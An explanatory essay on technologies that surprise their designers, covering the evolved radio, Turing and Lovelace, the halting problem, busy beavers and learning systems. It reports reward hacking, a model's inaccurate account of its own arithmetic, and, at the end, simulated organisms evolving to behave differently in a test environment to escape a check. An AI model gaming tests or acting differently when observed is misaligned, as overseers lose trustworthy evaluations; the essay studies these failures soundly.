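# Designer surprise: when a technology does what its own designers did not anticipate

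## What it means for a technology to surprise its designers

Designer surprise is an outcome of a technology that differs from what its designers expected. Machines and software usually behave much as their designers intended, but sometimes they do something else even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a program may win a game by a method its programmers had never seen, or a learning system may turn out to have an ability that nobody tried to give it. Designer surprise matters to engineers because they tend to test for the failures they have thought of. It also matters to decision theorists because the orthodox theory of rational choice starts from a list of everything that might happen.

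### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to have a computer design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so the aim was a 25 kHz (25,000 cycles a second) oscillator with no capacitors.

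Nobody drew the circuit. The researchers plugged ten transistors into a board full of programmable switches and left the switch settings to an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, breeds the high scorers by mixing their settings and changing a few at random, and repeats the cycle over many generations. The candidates here were real circuits on a laboratory bench, with no simulation involved. The scoring rule, or fitness function, was this:

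$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz} \\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the output's amplitude and *f* its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken across 2 milliseconds, and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency is 1 for a steady signal and falls as the frequency varies more. The bracket is largest when the frequency matches the target. The lone *a* rewards a strong output even if it is just noise. Layzell added it to get the search started, after first rewarding only true oscillation and finding that a network of transistors almost never starts to oscillate by chance.

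Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits were producing a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, with metal tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. The waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds, only fifty cycles at the target frequency, for the circuits to score well. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

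The formula does not take into account where a signal comes from. Graham-Rowe (2002) wrote in the *New Scientist* report *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* that the circuit "had cheated", but the formula was the only rule, and the circuit did not break it.

The designers had anticipated some stray signals. They set the cutoff at 60 Hz because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz, and they did not want to mistake this hum for oscillation. In earlier experiments, Layzell had also found circuits that stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, because they had been grounded through it. So the two researchers knew that evolved circuits could depend on things in the room, but they had guarded only against mains hum, not radio signals.

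### Three grades of surprise

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who run evolutionary algorithms, defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those rest on intuition, past experience or theory. It stresses that surprise is a fact about the experimenter's experience. A circuit, for example, is surprising only relative to somebody's expectation. The definition does not specify how the expectation went wrong.

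An *improbable outcome* is one the designers had considered and thought unlikely. This grade of surprise is easy to measure with *Shannon surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer had assigned to the outcome. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) lists it among the standard measures. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. An outcome the designers had considered and ruled out entirely has an assigned probability of zero, so its surprise is infinite.

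An *uncomputed consequence* follows from what the designers knew, but they had not worked it out. Similarly, anyone who can multiply knows how to find the product of two twenty-digit numbers, but will not know the answer until they calculate it.

An *unconceived possibility* is one the designers never considered. They did not assign it a probability, so Shannon's formula, which takes the logarithm of a probability, cannot be applied to it.

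The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a similar division for creative ideas in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). Some ideas surprise because they are unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby. Others surprise because people had not realised that the ideas fit a style of thinking they already had. A third kind seem impossible until somebody has them. These kinds closely match the three grades, but the third match is imperfect because a person may have already conceived of an idea and dismissed it as impossible. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026), which uses Boden's scheme to assess music made by machines, finds the second kind of surprise much harder to quantify than unlikelihood.

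The evidence suggests, though not decisively, that the radio was a possibility Bird and Layzell had not conceived of. They guarded against mains hum but not against radio, as one would expect if radio had not occurred to them. Yet they knew that noise earned points, and presumably knew that computers give off radio waves and that a strip of metal can act as an aerial, so much of the result followed from things they already knew. When the grades overlap like this, it seems right to treat the case as unconceived, because people don't calculate the answers to questions they haven't thought to ask, and nobody had asked about radio.

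Whether an outcome counts as a surprise also depends largely on how specifically it is described. After the episode with the oscilloscope, the designers could almost have predicted that some circuit would exploit something in the room, but not that one would turn into a radio receiver.

The grade of surprise also depends on the person. If a radio engineer had looked over the board beforehand and said that it might pick up a broadcast, though probably not strongly enough to matter, the result would have been merely improbable for that engineer. For a colleague who knew the scoring rule and the physics equally well, and was asked about interference but never worked out the answer, it would have been an uncomputed consequence. One pseudonymous commenter in the MetaFilter thread *A selforganising electronic circuit has stunned engineers* (2002) denied that the result was surprising, arguing that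 it is difficult to design such devices so that they do *not* act as receivers. The commenter may be right about the electronics, but already knew the result when making the remark.

### What surprises, and whether anyone minds

The radio was a surprising *means* to a goal the designers had set. The search reached a high score in a way they had not expected. An *ability* can also surprise designers, as when a system does a task better than they expected or does one they never set. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, mention how well neural networks turned out to handle noisy input, which helped bring them into commercial software for reading printed text.

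Other surprises come from *interaction* with things outside the design. Some of Layzell's genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. Surprises also come from *use*, when people take up the technology in their own work. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews cites a hospital that introduced a computerised system for entering doctors' orders to reduce medical error. Patient deaths rose significantly afterwards, because the system did not perform in real conditions as its planners had anticipated.

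Surprises can do serious harm, as that case shows, but they can also be welcome. Layzell told Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that the radio had inspired "a mixture of respect and humor", like a child's original solution to a common problem. The two researchers had good reason to be pleased, because they were interested in how new sense organs evolve and argued that their circuit was only the second device ever to have built its own sensor in a way comparable to nature's. A manufacturer who needed a 25 kHz oscillator would have rejected it. Bird later wrote that such behaviour is possible only because the builders relax many conventional engineering constraints. Those constraints normally keep a product predictable. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, judge that a surprise that takes engineers completely aback is almost always a nasty one.

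### What does not count

Designer surprise differs from malfunction. A part malfunctions when it fails to meet its specification, and manufacturers expect some malfunctions and set their warranties accordingly. In the evolved radio, the transistors worked normally and the algorithm ran as written. Ronald and Sipper invented an example in which an engineer uses a neural network to build a face scanner for a town hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at the door, because the lighting there is different. The engineer's expectation was wrong, but nothing in the scanner has broken. Since engineers know that light affects images, this looks like an uncomputed consequence.

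Random results that a system's makers planned for do not count as designer surprise. People who build a dice-rolling machine, for example, do not expect to know the next number. Similarly, Layzell's algorithm altered circuits at random, so nobody could have predicted the winning switch settings, and nobody had tried to.

A harder case is the designer who expects to be surprised. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to "planning your own surprise birthday party". An engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors may be unable to explain how it does the job, and may have known from the start that this would happen. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led work on the Go program AlphaGo at the AI company DeepMind, similarly says it "should come as no surprise" that such systems discover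 things unknown to humans. A person can predict that such discoveries will happen without predicting which ones, when, or whether anyone will like them, so each discovery can still surprise the person who made the prediction.

A technology can surprise users, operators and onlookers without surprising its designers. A driver, for example, may be startled by a feature that the designers planned and described in the manual. When AlphaGo played a famously odd move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Go players were so shocked, Silver recalls, that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. Their shock alone is not evidence of what the programmers expected.

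Finally, an effect can be unintended without being unexpected. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and warns the patient not to drive, expecting drowsiness that nobody wants. Similarly, Layzell did not want noisy amplifiers but knowingly accepted them when rewarding noise to get the search started.

### Whose expectation, and how anyone can tell

A large system may have hundreds of designers, and they will not all have expected the same thing. If a team counted as surprised only when every member was, designer surprise would be extremely rare in big organisations, and if one surprised member were enough, it would be constant. The most useful standard is probably what the people responsible for the relevant part believed when they chose the design, the safeguards and the tests. By that standard, a team can still be surprised by a problem that one engineer foresaw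 but told nobody about, though the engineer's worry shows that somebody with the team's knowledge could conceive of the outcome. Better communication might have prevented this kind of failure, which makes it different from one that nobody had thought of.

A dated forecast is the best evidence of what designers expected, since nobody can adjust it afterwards. Bird and Layzell's paper contains none for the radio. Design documents are the next best evidence, and the 60 Hz threshold is of this kind because it shows a worry that was built into the scoring rule. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), on safety engineering for AI systems that act on their own, bases a procedure on such written expectations. Engineers write down the outcomes they anticipate for each goal. While the system runs, a monitor flags any observation that differs from every anticipated outcome by more than a margin the engineers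 fixed beforehand. A possibility that someone discussed but left out of the document will therefore register as a surprise.

Most known cases rest on later testimony, which is weaker evidence. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate afterward how predictable an event was. They mainly caution readers, who may find the anecdotes obvious once they have heard the explanation, and they think experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. But memory can also err in the opposite direction. In *I could never have expected it to happen*, Mazursky and Ofir (1990) found that after unexpected events, people may insist that they did not expect them, and recall their earlier predictions as further from the outcome than hindsight bias would suggest. A designer's account of being astonished, told years later and after being retold, could be exaggerated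 in this way.

### Some vocabulary: training and deciding

The Sussex experiment resembles, on a small scale, how developers now make AI systems. A *model* here is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and *training* is the automatic process of adjusting them. When developers train a model on data, the training program compares the model's output with examples, such as labelled images or the next word in a text, and shifts the values to bring the output closer. When they use *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, receives a numerical score as a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Dharna and colleagues explain that developers of today's large models typically do both, starting with vast amounts of text from the internet and then using reward to teach skills such as mathematics and coding.

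Developers write the training procedure and the objective, and the training produces the behaviour. When the objective differs from what they wanted, the result can be *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and so hides things under the tables. The evolved radio also fits this definition.

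The vocabulary of decision theory is just as close at hand. Bird and Layzell themselves describe conventional engineering as a choice among alternatives, given an environment that the engineer knows either for certain or as a set of probabilities, with the aim of maximising some measure of fitness or utility. Decision theorists call the alternatives *acts* and the possible conditions of the world *states*. An act together with a state yields an *outcome*. *Probability* measures how likely the decision-maker takes each state to be, and *utility* how good each outcome would be. Expected-utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, recommends the act with the highest total when each utility is weighted by its probability:

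$$EU(\text{act}) = \sum_{\text{states}} P(\text{state}) \times U(\text{outcome of the act in that state})$$

Layzell's decision to reward noise would look something like this, with invented numbers:

| | Oscillation starts without help (0.02) | Oscillation starts only if noise earns points (0.48) | Oscillation never starts (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward noise** | oscillator: 10 | oscillator: 10 | wasted run: −1 |
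| **Reward only oscillation** | oscillator: 10 | wasted run: −1 | wasted run: −1 |

Rewarding noise has an expected payoff of 0.02 × 10 + 0.48 × 10 + 0.50 × (−1) = 4.5. Rewarding only oscillation has an expected payoff of 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.78, so on these figures Layzell was right to reward noise. The columns make up the *state space*, the list of all the ways the world might be that the model allows for, and their probabilities add up to 1. No column covers a laboratory in which the circuit board picks up signals from the computers.

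## Why the people who write a program may not know what it will do

A computer follows its program exactly, and people wrote either the program or the procedure that produced it, so it can seem that they should know what the computer will do. People were arguing about this a century before the first working electronic computer.

### Can a machine take its makers by surprise?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had planned and never completed. In her view the Engine originated nothing and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), computer pioneers of the twentieth century seem to have overlooked her work until one of them, Douglas Hartree, discussed it in a book of 1949. Alan Turing had been answering Hartree's doubts about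 computers since 1947. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, named the remark "Lady Lovelace's objection" and treated it as an argument against thinking machines. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The Engine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Whatever follows from an order was already in the order.
3. So the Engine originates nothing.
4. What was already in people's own orders cannot surprise them.
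5. So a machine can never take its makers by surprise.

Lovelace asserted the first and third steps, and the second connects them. The last two are a later variant, which Turing thought was an improvement because he could answer it directly. Lovelace said nothing about surprise, and she would probably have rejected step 4. She stressed that the Engine could solve problems nobody had already worked out. She even imagined inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and having the Engine use them to produce numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought to obtain.

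Turing replied to step 4 that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he often did too little calculation to know what to expect, or did it in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage was the same in two places, forget the assumption, and then find that the experiment came out differently than he expected. He argued that people who think this impossible assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Decision theorists build the same assumption into their models as an axiom called logical omniscience. Turing granted that the assumption was often useful, but it is false of every real person, and step 4 fails without it.

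A wrong guess about a voltage is a fairly minor surprise, though, because someone who corrects it learns one fact and goes on thinking about circuits as before. After AlphaGo's odd move in 2016, by contrast, expert Go players had to reconsider strategic assumptions that most of them shared. A defender of Lovelace can concede that the voltages surprised Turing and say that only this deeper kind of surprise bears on originality. The defender can add that the credit for it belongs to the experts, who saw what the move meant. Turing anticipated part of this reply. He pointed out that finding anything surprising takes a creative mental act, whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine.

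A deep surprise doesn't have to come from a possibility that nobody had conceived of. AlphaGo's move was one of the legal moves that any player could have listed, but it still changed how people saw the game. Even a shallow surprise can cause trouble for engineers, because one wrong number can make a bridge or a circuit fail.

Lovelace was right that the Engine's behaviour came only from its instructions and its data, and Turing agreed with Hartree that she had no evidence for crediting it with more. But he added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns. Such a machine could surprise people whether or not it really *originated* anything, just as landslides surprise people without originating anything in Lovelace's sense.

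### The program that beat its programmer

Ten years after Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the same attitude. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main evidence was computers that IBM had programmed to play checkers (draughts).

The simplest game-playing programs score each legal move by adding up factors such as the pieces it gains and the mobility it gives, each multiplied by a weight:

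$$\text{score}(m) = w_1 f_1(m) + w_2 f_2(m) + \dots + w_k f_k(m)$$

The program then plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, opponents come to find its play rigid. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games and changes the weights to fit the wins better than the losses. Suppose move X gains one piece and no mobility, while move Y gains no pieces and three units of mobility. With weights of 5 for a piece and 1 for mobility, X scores 5 and Y scores 3. If the program raises the weight on mobility to 2, Y scores 6, so the program plays Y instead. The programmer chose the two factors and the rule for adjusting the weights, but did not choose move Y.

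Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them, though still clumsy in the endgame. Their tactics could be quite unforeseen, and he concluded that their makers did not have "completely effective control" over them. He conceded that people may never be able to build a machine whose behaviour they could not eventually understand, but he worried that the understanding might come too late to be of use.

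Arthur Samuel of IBM started work on a checkers program in the early 1950s, and American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the program began beating him quite early on. Samuel nevertheless thought Wiener was wrong, and he replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply. A machine is not a genie, Samuel wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

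Samuel was right if "put in" means that the program and its inputs determine the output. Leaving random numbers aside, a checkers program that starts from the same weights and studies the same games will always end up playing the same way. But if "put in" means that the programmer knew what would come out, Samuel's own defeats are evidence against him, since someone who knew every move in advance should rarely lose. Much of what goes in also comes from elsewhere. Samuel wrote the rule for learning from games, but the games contained moves he had not written.

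Wiener claimed too much when he inferred a loss of control from superior play. Samuel could still switch the program off, reset its weights or refuse to play, and it had surpassed him only at checkers. But Wiener was right that designers can build something that outperforms them and whose particular choices they cannot foresee.

After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) returned to their dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". But he also observed that in 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited and had thought them incapable of storing and processing information, which became their main use. Samuel judged that Wiener could not have foreseen how fast, complex and cheap computers would become. This judgement is about the technology as a whole, so it is compatible with Samuel's view that a single program produces only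 what people put into it, but it is odd coming from someone so confident of that view.

### Computation: what no general method can foresee

Turing could have based his case on a proof he published in 1937 rather than on his own haste. He had proved that no mechanical method can answer certain questions about every program, such as whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists now call this question the halting problem.

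The usual modern proof assumes that a perfect checker exists, a program that takes the text of any other program, together with an input, and always reports correctly whether that program will stop. A second program, called Contrary, uses this checker. Given the text of some program, Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when fed its own text. If the checker reports that the program would stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker reports that it would run for ever, Contrary stops. When Contrary is fed its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker reports. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

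The logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. It is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "password", but no general method can determine whether a program will ever print a certain password. One can take any program that never prints it and add a final line that does. The enlarged program prints the password if and only if the original program stops, so a perfect password checker would also solve the halting problem. Rice showed that no general method can check for any property of a program's input-output behaviour, except properties that all programs have or that none has.

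These theorems rule out any single method that works for every program. They do not show that any particular program is unpredictable, and every day programmers correctly predict what simple programs will do. Checkers that sometimes report "don't know" can also be very useful. A question with a time limit, such as whether a program will stop within a million steps, can be answered by running the program for that many steps. Some programming languages are so restricted that every program written in them stops.

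Real computers also have finite memories, so in principle the halting problem is solvable for them. A machine with *N* possible internal states, and no outside input, must either stop within *N* steps or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. This is little help in practice because *N* is so large. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer, a tiny machine by later standards, had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> states, a number with roughly 50,000 digits.

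Undecidability does not explain every surprise a program causes. Turing's misjudged voltages, for example, had nothing to do with it. The theorems matter because they show that no general method can predict what every program will do. Turing noted that nobody had proved that people are free of the same limits, so designers cannot assume that their insight will succeed where every checker fails.

Many calculations fall between the easy programs and the undecidable questions. They are certain to finish but have no known shortcut. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, turns any text into a number of fixed length. Its designers publish every line of it, but no one, including them, knows how to find the number for a new text without doing the calculation.

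### Five rows that run for 47 million steps

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that shows how hard it can be to predict what even a very short program will do. The entries are *Turing machines*, imaginary computers with an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. A machine reads one square at a time. Its program is a table that lists, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Every machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. Among machines with a given number of states, the winner is the one that runs longest before stopping, and it is called the *busy beaver*. Machines that never stop do not count.

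Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the winner for five states. This is the whole program:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| **B** | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| **C** | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
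| **D** | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| **E** | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

The first four steps produce four 1s in a row and leave the machine in state A, reading the third 1. On step 5 it moves left to the second 1 and enters state C. On step 6 it replaces that 1 with a 0, moves left again and enters state E. The machine would have stopped if this square had held a 0, but it holds a 1, so on step 7 the machine erases that 1 as well and returns to state A. It then fills the gap and extends the row, and after step 15 there are six 1s.

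The machine therefore stops when, in state C, it reads a 1 that has a 0 immediately to its left. Its run lasts 47,176,870 steps. A modern computer can easily run that many, but a person doing one step a second, day and night, would need about eighteen months. The longest runs for machines with one, two, three and four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps, so hardly anyone would expect a five-state machine to run for so long.

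Specialists did not foresee how long a five-state machine could run before halting. A contest in Dortmund in 1983 produced one that ran for 134,467 steps. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* dates Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock's discovery of the one that runs longest before halting to September 1989. The next year Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the longest. Contributors to an online collaboration finished the proof in 2024.

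They had to show that every other five-state machine either stops sooner or never stops. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables. After removing duplicates and rows that a machine can never reach, Blanchard and colleagues still had 181,385,789 machines to check. They wrote *deciders*, programs that each settle the question for a large family of machines, and were left with 13 machines that needed individual proofs. One of these settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, too many for anyone to have discovered the loop by running the machine one step at a time.

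With six states the numbers become absurd. BusyBeaverWiki gives this lower limit for the longest run, from a machine found in June 2025:

$$S(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 8$$

The expression 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The limit uses that tower's value as the height of a second tower, and the second tower's value as the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out that nobody could physically write such numbers in standard notation.

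Some six-state machines are hard for a different reason. Researchers have worked out exactly what the machine they call Antihydra does. In effect it starts from 8 and keeps applying this rule:

$$H(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{3x}{2} & \text{if } x \text{ is even} \\[2ex] \dfrac{3x-1}{2} & \text{if } x \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as in coin tosses, this becomes less and less likely as the sequence goes on. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it ever stops at around 1 in 10<sup>224,394,394</sup>. But the sequence is not really random, and nobody has proved whether Antihydra stops. Running it for longer would settle the question only if it stopped.

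Reasoning can sometimes establish what a program will do when running it cannot. Mathematicians wrote a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and that two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed it the next day. The proof implies that the machine never stops. The mathematicians who wrote the machine knew every row of its table, but they could not have said at the time whether it would stop.

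### Learning: designers write the procedure

A person who writes a Turing machine chooses every row of its table, but developers who train a system choose the procedure and the objective, and the adjustments made during training produce the rest. Turing saw a reason to work this way, since he estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He proposed writing a simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it, partly with signals of reward and punishment.

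He also saw that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, he noted, people aim for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Someone who trains a machine gives up that aim in exchange for not having to write the program.

Turing explained that a learning machine's basic rules stay fixed while the machine changes other, lesser rules, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. He was answering readers who might find a learning machine paradoxical because a machine's rules are supposed to determine in advance how it will react to everything. The comparison also helps answer Samuel's objection, since a lawyer can know the procedure for amending the Constitution without knowing which amendments will pass.

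Training data also don't fully determine what a system learns. Suppose a learning system has to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4. Doubling each number gives 8, while adding 1, then 2, then 3 gives 7, and both rules fit the data perfectly. The developers may have doubling in mind and never notice the alternative, because both rules pass every test that uses only the first three numbers. The rule the system learns depends on details of the training procedure that nobody chose for that purpose. Large models learn from far more examples, which exclude many wrong rules, but they also have far more adjustable values and are used on far more kinds of new cases.

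This cause tends to produce surprises about *how* a system behaves in conditions unlike its training. If the developers know the alternatives, they can add an example that distinguishes between those alternatives, and here a fourth number would be enough.

### Search: any route the designers left open

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or some other criterion. He illustrated searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program that tries 51, 52, 53 and so on reaches the answer, 81, on its thirty-first attempt. The programmer specified exactly what would count as a correct answer without knowing which number it would be.

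A search with only one possible answer leaves little room for surprise. But Turing thought that a search for satisfactory behaviour probably has very many solutions, which may have little in common except that they meet the criterion. An engineer searching by hand considers only a few of them and rejects others without noticing, because they seem silly, dangerous or outside the spirit of the job. An automatic search applies only the restrictions someone has written down. For example, Bird and Layzell's algorithm had a rule against using mains hum but none against using radio signals.

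Wiener described the danger with a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. Samuel was right that a machine is not a genie, but this problem can arise even when a machine has no will of its own. The factory's program follows the owner's instruction, which left out the need to sell the bottles.

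A search can also surprise people when its objective is exactly right. Busy beaver researchers want the machine that runs longest, and that is exactly what they search for. Their search through five-state tables has still turned up machines that use methods nobody designed, including one that runs two counters in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. Blanchard and colleagues compare such machines to deep-sea life, since people found them only by exploring. Better objectives would prevent much reward hacking, but they would not make the results of a powerful search predictable.

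### Interaction: how the combinations grow

The fourth cause needs neither learning nor search. Designers may understand each component of a system and still not know what the components will do together. In a system with *n* components, each can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting that way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. Each component is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible selections of any size. Leaving out the empty selection and the *n* single components gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1 groups of two or more.

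| Components | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 1.1 × 10<sup>301</sup> |

Engineers could test every pair of components in a system of 100 if one test per pair were enough, but testing every possible group of components would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests a second.

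One test per pair is usually not enough either, because components have internal states. Turing observed that joining two machines adds their storage capacities. Capacity is the logarithm of the number of states, so the numbers of states multiply. Two Manchester computers together would have had 2<sup>330,000</sup> states, the square of the number for one.

These figures are upper limits on the number of places a surprise might lie. The practical problem is smaller, because most groups of components never affect one another in any way that matters and engineers deliberately keep parts separate. If they divide 100 components into ten modules of ten, and allow only one connection between each pair of modules, they have 450 pairs to check inside modules and 45 between them, for a total of 495 instead of 4,950.

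The separation saves work only if it is real. Ten transistors make only 45 pairs, which a person could check in a day, but the evolved radio also depended on tracks in the circuit board and on computers elsewhere in the room, which no one had listed as components. Each component missing from a list of *n* adds *n* uncounted pairs and roughly doubles the number of groups.

### Is it only ignorance?

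All four causes involve, almost by definition, something the designers did not know, and in many cases they could have learned it with more effort. Turing, for example, could have measured his voltages. He also pointed out that anyone with a machine's complete table can predict its behaviour by having another computer work through it, provided that the second computer is fast enough. Designers can therefore often find out what a program will do by running it first somewhere safe.

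A trial run shows designers what a program will do only for the inputs and surroundings they supply, and it may take as long as the real run. To learn more than that, they need an argument that covers cases they have not run, which can take a great deal of work. For Turing machines with five states, hundreds of people joined the discussions, and the central computer-checked proof runs to 27,274 lines. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,094 six-state machines were still undecided in August 2026. Line for line, most commercial software is far easier to reason about than machines chosen for their difficulty, but there is also vastly more of it.

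Observing a program's outputs may not be enough to predict what it will do, even when the program is small. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and, given any sixteen-digit number, returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

People who can see inside a program do better. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built a system around the AI model Gemini that records a Turing machine's tape and state as it runs. The system finds repeating patterns, proposes short arithmetic rules that would produce them, tests the rules on further runs, and proves in Lean that they are exact. It found such rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, and supplied proofs or new rules for fifteen more that people had already studied.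 The researchers then understood the eleven machines about as completely as anyone can understand a mechanism, but they still did not know whether the machines ever stop. Antihydra's rules are equally exact, and nobody knows whether it stops either.

Trained models present the opposite difficulty, because developers can read every number inside one but have no short rules that explain what the numbers do. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing which internal features of a language model lead to a particular answer. They had set out to show that the model wrote rhyming verse without planning ahead, but found that features for possible rhyming words were active before it began the line. In simple addition, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead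 described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method could therefore reveal errors in both the developers' beliefs about the model and the model's account of itself. But it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to work through. Such inspection can explain selected answers after the fact, but it is far from predicting everything a model will do.

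Designers also have to think of a question before they can investigate it. Nobody in Bird and Layzell's laboratory had asked about radio. The Anthropic researchers had thought to ask about planning, so they could use the evidence to correct their first answer, which was wrong.

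## Recorded cases of behaviour that designers had not planned

For decades, researchers passed on stories like the one about the evolved radio mostly by word of mouth. When a program exploited a bug, its programmers usually fixed the bug, reran the experiment and published only the final version. Since 2018, two groups have collected such stories in writing.

### Two collections

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, a field that covers evolutionary algorithms and simulated organisms. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors.

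In one account, Charles Ofria was studying how simulated organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop mutations from making them reproduce faster. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them.

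Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each line of descent and deleting any organism that was about to out-reproduce its ancestors. The original design depended on organisms behaving the same way in the test as elsewhere. Ofria does not seem to have considered that they might behave differently, so this was probably an unconceived possibility.

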